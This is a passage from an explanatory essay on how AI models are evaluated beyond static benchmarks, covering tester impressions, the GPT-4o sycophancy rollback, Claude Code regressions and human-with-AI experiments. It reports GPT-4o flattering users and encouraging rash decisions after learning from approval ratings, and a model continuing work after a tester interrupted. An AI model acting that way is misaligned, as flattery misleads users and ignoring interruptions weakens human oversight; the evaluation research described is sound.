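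Many of the testers' complaints could be counted. When they asked for 1,000 words, the model wrote 1,288. A request for three to six themes produced eight, and a request for eight to 12 quotations produced 43. Five of 27 quotations weren't in the source. A static test could catch all of these faults. The testers also found that, at its highest effort setting, the model sometimes kept working after a tester had interrupted to ask what it was doing. A static test would have more trouble catching this because it only happens when someone interrupts.

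In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking the next version of the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. His own checks and those of other AI systems found no major errors in the result, but the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course website with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

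Mollick wonders whether the fault lay in his taste, his prompt or the model, and says it is sometimes hard to tell. He could have initially asked for a playful site for adults, and another professor might have liked the fifteen-week version. A reviewer like him, who tries one prompt and then improves it, can't separate these explanations. But the exchange does show how much guidance the model needed, which a single graded answer would not.

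Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra come closest to what the survey respondents described. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it can solve extremely hard problems but says it is bad at working out what the user wants, and reports that most feedback was negative. In a launch post quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new models very smart but acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with".

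Even so, reviewers disagreed. The Chinese technology site ifanr published hands-on tests by two different testers on the same day. *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026) praises Astra's 3D modelling, games and web design but finds it weak at writing, long tasks and communication. *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026) concludes that the many bad reviews were a little unfair.

A stronger model may also add nothing for a particular job. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reserves Fable 5.2 for difficult tasks and uses Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most others, including editing, where he finds it "actively better". Some benchmarks did show this. He notes that Opus 5.5 still led on two, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, in which a judge assesses a finished piece of work.

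Reviewers usually publish within days of a release, when the novelty is greatest and before they can see how the model performs over months of use. Companies also influence what gets reviewed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, published an enthusiastic report on the earlier GPT-6 Astra after using more than 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It was also testing rival models on similar work, but said it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had offered the most generous trial limits.

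### An update that users liked

The best-documented case of a company overruling its own testers' impressions is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

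OpenAI first ran offline evaluations of the update, using fixed sets of tests for abilities such as maths and coding and for qualities such as personality. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new model.

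OpenAI's experts had tested the model in conversations the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh these vague concerns against good metrics, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

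Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but it doesn't mean a company should always side with uneasy testers. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine. If this happens with most updates, their unease is a weak warning, even though it was justified this time.

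User approval itself helped cause the failure. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model learned to write answers that people rated highly. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured approval again, partly with the same kind of ratings. People may well give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, and neither the training nor the test measured whether the advice had proved useful a week later.

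Early usage and feedback made the problem clear within two days of the model reaching everyone. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers look good, and to give interactive testing more weight. It also began to add tests to its release process for sycophancy, which the vibe checks had found but nobody had been measuring.

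In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. That is true of tone, but it explains little about this failure, because a model that encourages rash decisions is bad for people across a wide range of tastes.

### Complaints that internal tests did not reproduce

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate product changes. The decline looked general and erratic because the changes affected different users at different times.

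On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It did this because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had measured the trade-off correctly in this case, but Anthropic had underestimated how much users would mind the drop in intelligence.

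A bug caused more puzzling symptoms. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Users found that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug.

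The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause, which it fixed on 10 April. A benchmark that starts a fresh session for each task would never have triggered the bug, because it appeared only when a user returned to a session after an hour away.

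The last change was an instruction to keep replies short, with at most 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no drop in its chosen evaluations and released it on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time to see its effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A broader static test would have been enough to catch the drop before release.

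All three problems were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves, as Willison (2026) pointed out. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change. Someone who ran a standard benchmark through the API in March and again in April would have had no reason to expect a different score, although many Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Users were right that something was wrong, but their complaints were a slow and noisy signal. Anthropic began looking into them in early March and at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The most useful reports came from people who used the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Publicly documented cases are also a skewed sample, because companies write long explanations when they find a fault but seldom when complaints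 lead nowhere. The GPT-4o and Claude Code cases show that users and testers can notice problems that internal tests miss, but they don't show what share of complaints are justified.

### How many comparisons are enough

People can also be wrong about their own experience. Software developers, for example, have believed an AI assistant was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Even an honest and perceptive tester may have tried too few prompts to learn anything.

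Suppose someone compares two models on 20 prompts and prefers model A in 12 cases and model B in 8. A 60% win rate sounds like a preference. To check, assume that the person has no real preference, so that each choice is like a coin toss. With C(20, k) as the number of ways to get k wins in 20 comparisons, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(20, 12) + C(20, 13) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 263,950 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.50

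Half of all people with no preference would get a result at least this lopsided. If the same person preferred A in 120 of 200 comparisons, the win rate would still be 60%, but the same calculation would give a p of about 0.006, making chance alone a poor explanation.

| Wins for model A | Win rate | Two-sided p | 95% range for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 0.50 | about 36% to 81% |
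| 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.04 | about 51% to 91% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 0.006 | about 53% to 67% |

With 20 prompts, one model must win 15 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A tester who prefers model A 60% of the time would give it that many wins in only about one test out of eight. Informal testing can therefore reveal a large difference, such as a model that ignores every word limit, but it will usually miss a modest one, especially since most reviewers try far fewer than 20 prompts per task.

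The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that there are no ties. Twenty questions about the same spreadsheet are closer to one test than to twenty. More comparisons also don't reduce bias. If the tester knows which model wrote each answer and expects the new one to be better, 120 wins out of 200 may reflect that expectation rather than better answers.

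## Experiments with people who ask a chatbot for answers

Experiments can show whether people get more answers right with a model's help, which impressions can't. Researchers put the same questions to the model alone, to people alone and to people who can ask the model. If benchmark scores were a good guide, the model with the higher score would also help people more.

Lee and colleagues, whose 2022 study included the crossword puzzles, made an early attempt at this. Their framework, HALIE, classifies measurements in three ways. A measurement can cover the final output or the process behind it, such as the number of messages a person sent. It can come from a third party or from the person who used the model. It can assess quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. A standard benchmark covers only one of the eight resulting combinations, a third party's assessment of the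 output's quality.

In the crossword experiment, 350 paid workers spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles while chatting with one of four models, then rated how helpful the model had been. TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got the best ratings on every puzzle. But its users got a significantly higher share of letters right on only one puzzle, and were significantly less accurate on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent but wrong answers for help. For example, when a player asked which vice president had resigned from office, TextDavinci named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. Still, the top-rated model did have the most accurate users across all the puzzles. They got 63% of the letters right, compared with between 47% and 56% for users of the other models.

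Lee and colleagues also gave 342 people multiple-choice questions from MMLU and found two reversals like those in the invented table of models A and B. On nutrition, the model that scored lowest by itself tied for the best results with people. On US foreign policy, Davinci scored highest by itself and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo. However, these results rest on six questions per subject, and Lee and colleagues say such cases were in the minority.

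### The same questions with and without people

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, ran a much larger version of this experiment. They used 396 MMLU questions on elementary, high school and college maths, conceptual physics and moral scenarios, all of which had passed two checks for errors. They recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and published their main analysis plan in advance.

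Each participant got one subject and one model, both chosen at random. The model was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but participants saw only the name "AI Chatbot". They answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot's help. In the "direct-to-AI" condition, they could message the chatbot straight away. In the "answer-first" condition, they had to choose an answer before messaging it. Answer-first shows how the same person's answer changes with help, while direct-to-AI is probably closer to how people normally use a chatbot. Participants had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

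Chang and colleagues also tested both models alone, collecting 50 answers to each question. In the letter-only version, the model had to reply with A, B, C or D, as in the usual MMLU procedure. In the free-text version, it received the question and options with no further instructions, and GPT-4o extracted the final answer from its response.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its letter-only column is for prompts that included five solved examples.

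| Subject | Model | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with model, direct-to-AI | People with model, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 | 90 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 | 90 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 | 73 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 | 52 |
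| | Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 | 48 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 | 84 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 | 78 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 | 74 |

On average, the letter-only score differed by 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using the same model. It was usually too low, probably because a model that has to answer with one letter can't write out its working. The free-text score was off by 10 points, so about half of the mismatch came from the answer format, which benchmark makers can change without involving users. According to Chang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues had compared their participants with letter-only scores, so the format may also have caused some of the reversals in that earlier study.

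The remaining error differed between the two models. GPT-4o's free-text score was higher than its users' accuracy in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama's free-text score was close to its users' accuracy in maths but more than 20 points below it on moral scenarios.

As a result, the two models' scores were much closer once people were involved. GPT-4o led by 25 points in the free-text test, but by only 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in answer-first. Chang and colleagues point out that a small model that runs on the user's own device may be the better choice if it does only slightly worse. The researchers also included GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, in an early trial run, but dropped it from the main study because they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

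But GPT-4o still matched or beat Llama in every subject. The experiment shows that a benchmark can exaggerate the difference between two models, which is a weaker finding than if their ranking had reversed. Some narrowing of the gap is also inevitable, because people bring their own knowledge. Someone who ignored the chatbot would get the same score with either model.

Subtracting the accuracy people achieved alone gives a better estimate of how much each model contributed. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o raised accuracy from 55% to 75%. Llama raised it from 58% to 67% in the direct-to-AI condition and to 70% in answer-first. GPT-4o therefore added about 20 points and Llama 8 to 12, so by this measure GPT-4o was roughly twice as helpful.

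Benchmark results were a poor guide to which questions people would get right. The correlation between a question's free-text accuracy and the accuracy of people using the same model was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in answer-first. With only a handful of human answers to some questions, some of that scatter must be chance. To find out how much, Chang and colleagues simulated people who were exactly as accurate as the model. For a question q with n human answers and a free-text accuracy of p, they drew a number of correct answers

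x ~ Binomial(n, p)

and used x/n as the simulated human accuracy. The correlations in these simulations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, so chance explains little of the gap. Knowing how well people did alone helped somewhat. A formula that combined people's own accuracy with the model's reached a correlation of 0.63 for direct-to-AI and 0.55 for answer-first.

### How right answers got lost

To explain these differences, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% mirrored the benchmark, meaning that the person's first real message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the model replied with an answer, and the person submitted that answer.

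In many of the others, the person asked a related but different question, often leaving out something important. One question in the study is which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not be a number that rounds to 500 to the nearest hundred. The answer is 559, but if the person leaves out the four options, almost any number is correct, and the model's reply may not help someone who has to pick a letter.

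The researchers examined questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts but that a person got wrong with its help. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time and a wrong answer 21% of the time. In 116 such conversations, Llama gave the right answer 23% of the time, no clear answer 34% of the time and a wrong answer 43% of the time. So people sometimes received the correct answer and didn't use it, but more often the model never gave it.

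Chang and colleagues blame the way people worded their prompts. In 69% of these failed conversations with GPT-4o, and 58% of those with Llama, the first real message was not a near-exact rephrasing of the question. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the same could be true of up to 66% of all the conversations in the study. Comparing the failed conversations with ones that ended well would be more convincing. Still, it is hard to see what else would make a model fail at a question it had just answered correctly 50 times in a row.

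With a model's help, people also correctly answered some questions that the model got right in fewer than 10% of its solo attempts. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the person the correct answer. In about 10%, it started with a wrong answer or none and reached the right one later in the conversation. People sometimes chose correctly even when the model's last answer was wrong, and did so more often with Llama, which made more mistakes for them to catch.

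The answer-first condition shows how these gains and losses add up. People who had been wrong on their own switched to the right answer 54% of the time after using the chatbot, while 10% of answers that had been right became wrong. If a is the share of questions that people get right alone, and these rates stay the same, their accuracy with help is

0.90a + 0.54(1 − a)

Someone who is right half the time alone would improve to 72% with the chatbot's help. The chatbot would lower people's accuracy only if they were already right more than about 84% of the time. But the rates are averages over both models and all subjects, and a weak model can be less useful than they imply. On moral scenarios, people in the Llama group were right 79% of the time alone, so the formula predicts 82% with help. They scored 74%, although the drop from 79% was small enough to be due to chance.

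The 34% figure also depends on the researchers' decision to disable copying and pasting of the question, partly to stop people from looking it up elsewhere. They argued that people with a question of their own usually have it in their head, with nothing to paste. That is reasonable for a passing thought, but less so for homework or a customer's email.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 participants nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could read the manual or ask an assistant that searched it for the five most relevant passages and passed them to a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Participants most often pasted the question into the assistant unchanged. If that didn't work, they split it into smaller questions, added context, or found a useful passage themselves and gave it to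 the assistant.

With all three models, people answered significantly more questions correctly than the assistant did when given each question once. The larger models clearly outperformed the smallest, but the difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions was no longer significant. As in *ChatBench*, involving people made a weaker model look more competitive. The study had fewer than 40 people per model, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It also had no group that used only the manual, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from people finding answers in the manual themselves.

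Participants sometimes got a wrong answer even when they pasted in the exact question. When asked how long a plane takes to turn around in the air at the standard rate, the assistant often gave the time for a full circle instead of a half circle, and many participants didn't notice. Satisfaction was also not a reliable sign of accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model matched the largest model's accuracy but got the lowest overall rating, while people rated the smallest and least accurate model almost as highly as the largest.

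### Medical advice

An exam question includes all the necessary information, whereas a person with a stomach ache has to work out what to mention. *ChatBench* probably understates how much can go wrong in such cases, and research on medical chatbots has found larger drops in accuracy.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) summarises controlled studies that used a set of medical scenarios. Language models were highly accurate when they received the scenarios directly, but when members of the public acted out the same scenarios in conversation with the same models, accuracy in assessing the condition fell by more than half, to about the level of people who had no model to ask. This was mainly because people had difficulty providing the necessary context. In other experiments, models did much worse when they received information over several turns than when they got it all at the start.

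This gives developers a reason to build chatbots that ask for missing details. A benchmark that supplies a complete case description can't measure that skill, because there is nothing left to ask. Two models with the same score on complete cases could perform very differently in practice if one asks how long the pain has lasted and the other guesses.

People can also fail to benefit when the model has received a full description. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 600 people in Germany, none of them medical professionals, each read one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants decided whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or treatment at home. They then read advice that the researchers had obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and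 decided again.

Accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. People's judgements did become more cautious with ChatGPT. The share of home-treatment cases they judged correctly fell from 16% to 8%, while the share for emergencies rose from 68% to 91%, although there were too few emergencies for that rise to be statistically significant. A single accuracy figure counts an unnecessary trip to the doctor and staying at home with an emergency as equal mistakes, but most patients would prefer the unnecessary trip.

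Before the trial, Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people who used one of the two tools while thinking aloud. One was fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, then felt confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others wanted the numbers that Ada gives, such as how many people out of 100 with these symptoms have a particular condition. An answer can thus contain the right diagnosis and still be hard to act on, which is close to what users mean by clarity and cognitive load.

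The trial's design didn't let participants ask ChatGPT a follow-up question, which might have cleared up some of the confusion. ChatGPT's advice may also have been only slightly better than the participants' own judgment, in which case even using it perfectly would have brought only a small improvement. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone made the right choice in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople alone in 47.3% to 62.4%.

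### Newer models and other people

People have largely moved on from the models in these experiments. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3 and one of its rivals, and GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family are also old by the standards of late 2026. Some later work still uses these models. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) used *ChatBench* to test versions of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B that developers had modified to reason better about what other people know and want. None of the modifications brought a statistically significant improvement.

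Stronger models could change the results in either direction. They may be better at guessing what a vague message means or asking the person to clarify it. But a model that scores higher alone also has more accuracy to lose when a person asks the question badly. In *ChatBench*, people using GPT-4o got fewer maths questions right than GPT-4o did alone, while people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

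*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well six leading newer models judged the urgency of 60 medical cases. They were right in 81.8% of cases with the original structured prompt, 78.7% with natural wording and a free answer, and 84.4% with natural wording and a forced choice of letter. These differences are much smaller than the 36-point gap between GPT-4o's letter-only and free-text scores in high school maths. Free answers also scored lower than forced choices here, so evaluators can't assume that free text is always the fairer test. No patients or other users took part. When the description was sparse, natural wording made the models more likely to underestimate the urgency, which could matter a great deal if real patients leave out details.

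The broadest recent evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update automatically. By October 2026 it had combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To put different tasks on one scale, it expresses each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of first group − average of second group) / standard deviation

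People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The *ChatBench* results for GPT-4o on maths follow the same pattern. The averages cover a very wide range of tasks and results, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with *ChatBench* is a good reason to think that its pattern was not limited to MMLU or to two old models.

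The AI-alone score assumes that someone has already written a complete question and, in *ChatBench*, four options that include the correct answer. Most users can't provide that, so for them the score is an estimate of what they could get from the model if they described their problem perfectly. It therefore doesn't show that people should let the model answer without them.

The participants in these experiments didn't choose the questions, and nothing in their lives depended on the answers, so the results don't show what people do with questions of their own. Someone worried about a tax bill might ask more carefully, check the answer elsewhere or give up sooner. Payment did little to replace that personal stake. When Chang and colleagues added the 10-cent bonus to a trial run, accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

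Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, although the studies differed in many other ways that could explain this. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann that measured people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, and found that these are separate skills. People who were better at understanding what others think and know did better with AI, but not when they worked alone. A model's accuracy with one group of users can therefore be a poor estimate of its accuracy with another, even if both groups would score the same without it.

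## Experiments with people who code or do office work with an assistant

An assistant for coding or office work can affect how long the work takes, how good it is, and how well the user understands the result. These outcomes don't always improve together, so a model can please its users while slowing them down or leaving them with code they don't understand.

### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed

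*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that score higher on coding benchmarks make programmers more productive. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and the rest had one of seven, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the person types. The models did not receive the task descriptions, so participants had to explain what they wanted.

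People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows the results for the three types of model that came in both forms, ordered from lowest to highest HumanEval score.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
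| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Models with higher benchmark scores saved people more time, although only the saving from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

Users' productivity gains were not proportional to the models' benchmark scores. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o brought no significant improvement over GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, better scores may bring no further practical benefit.

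Their data can't establish where that point is, or whether it exists. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people. The confidence interval for the 8.3% gain ran from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster and overlapped heavily with the interval for the 22.8% gain (2.8% to 38.7%). The researchers also added the GPT-4o group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

Still, there is a simple reason to expect diminishing returns. Suppose a programmer spends half of each task reading the instructions and checking the result, and a model speeds up only the other half, by a factor of s. As a share of the original time, the task now takes

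0.5 + 0.5/s

A model that doubles the speed of the writing cuts the total time by 25%. One that makes the writing ten times as fast cuts it by 45%, and no model can cut it by more than half.

The benefit also depended on the kind of task. With a model, people spent 26.3% less time on data manipulation and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval, the benchmark used to rank the models. Mozannar and colleagues treat this breakdown as only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a model helps people most with the tasks it is tested on.

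Users' preferences were a poor guide to how much time a model saved them. People accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, although it saved them more time than CodeLlama-7b. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies, and participants complained that its autocomplete suggestions often had little to do with their code. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, so the study doesn't clearly show that people accepted fewer suggestions from the model that saved them more time. How often people keep the suggestions they accept may be a better sign of usefulness, since those from CodeLlama-34b stayed in their code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b.

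### Faster office work, but not always better

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared many more models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report, analysing the results of a website test or assessing contracts with suppliers. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or no model. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 if an experienced professional rated the result at least 5 out of 7.

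People with a model worked faster and got better grades, averaging 3.91 compared with 3.32 for people without one. Each additional year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task, or 34% less over five years if the trend continued. This is good evidence that people benefit from progress in the models they use.

The 8% may not come entirely from newer models, however. Merali dated each model by the number of months since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and gave the group without AI a value of zero. If the calculation included that group, part of the apparent yearly improvement comes from having any model at all. Merali's attempt to separate the effect of more computing power in training from the effect of better methods is even weaker, because the estimate for computing power was not statistically significant.

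Each year of progress saved participants 10.7% of their time on analysis and writing, and 4.8% on tasks that needed other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Merali could not distinguish the 4.8% from zero. But participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, and assistants that can open the spreadsheet and make the chart themselves might well do better.

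The quality of the work followed a different pattern. For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced alone:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.3 |

People improved on the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they submitted worse work than the model produced alone. Testing the models alone would have correctly identified which one wrote the best report, but an employer would have learned almost nothing about which one staff would write the best reports with.

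Merali's explanation is that people can improve work that is slightly better than their own, but lower the quality of much better work towards their own level. The averages don't show how this happened. Some participants may have spoiled a good draft, while others may never have received one because they left out part of the task, as people often did in *ChatBench*. A grade of 5 doubled their pay, so they had good reason to submit an excellent answer if they had one and recognised it.

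Better models do lead to better work in some jobs. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

### Slower work that felt faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge an assistant's benefits comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on software projects they already contributed to. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

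Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they had spent. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

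S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers had expected an S of −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119, while the developers thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

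The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They had a good idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for replies and check the results, and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the developers' deep knowledge of them contributed to the slowdown. The AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that a developer picks up over five years.

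Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. This could explain why they felt faster, since an hour of reading suggestions may seem shorter than an hour of hard thinking, but the trial did not test that explanation. The lower effort might also be a reason to keep using the tool, since a programmer who is less tired at the end of the day may reasonably accept a small loss of speed if they know about it.

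Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% slower, and people new to a project or starting one from scratch might benefit much more.

### How far the slowdown still holds

The tools have since improved, and the slowdown is no longer a good estimate of their effect. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks.

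| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

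For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore believes the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than a year before, but it can't say by how much. Lower pay may also have discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

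METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, with no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This directly supports the idea that people get more done with a stronger model. But the study was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, so it doesn't show that the same advantage would apply to work that is harder to judge, such as writing a clear report.

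### What people say they gain

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times the speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but this adds little value if the chart wasn't worth a day's work.

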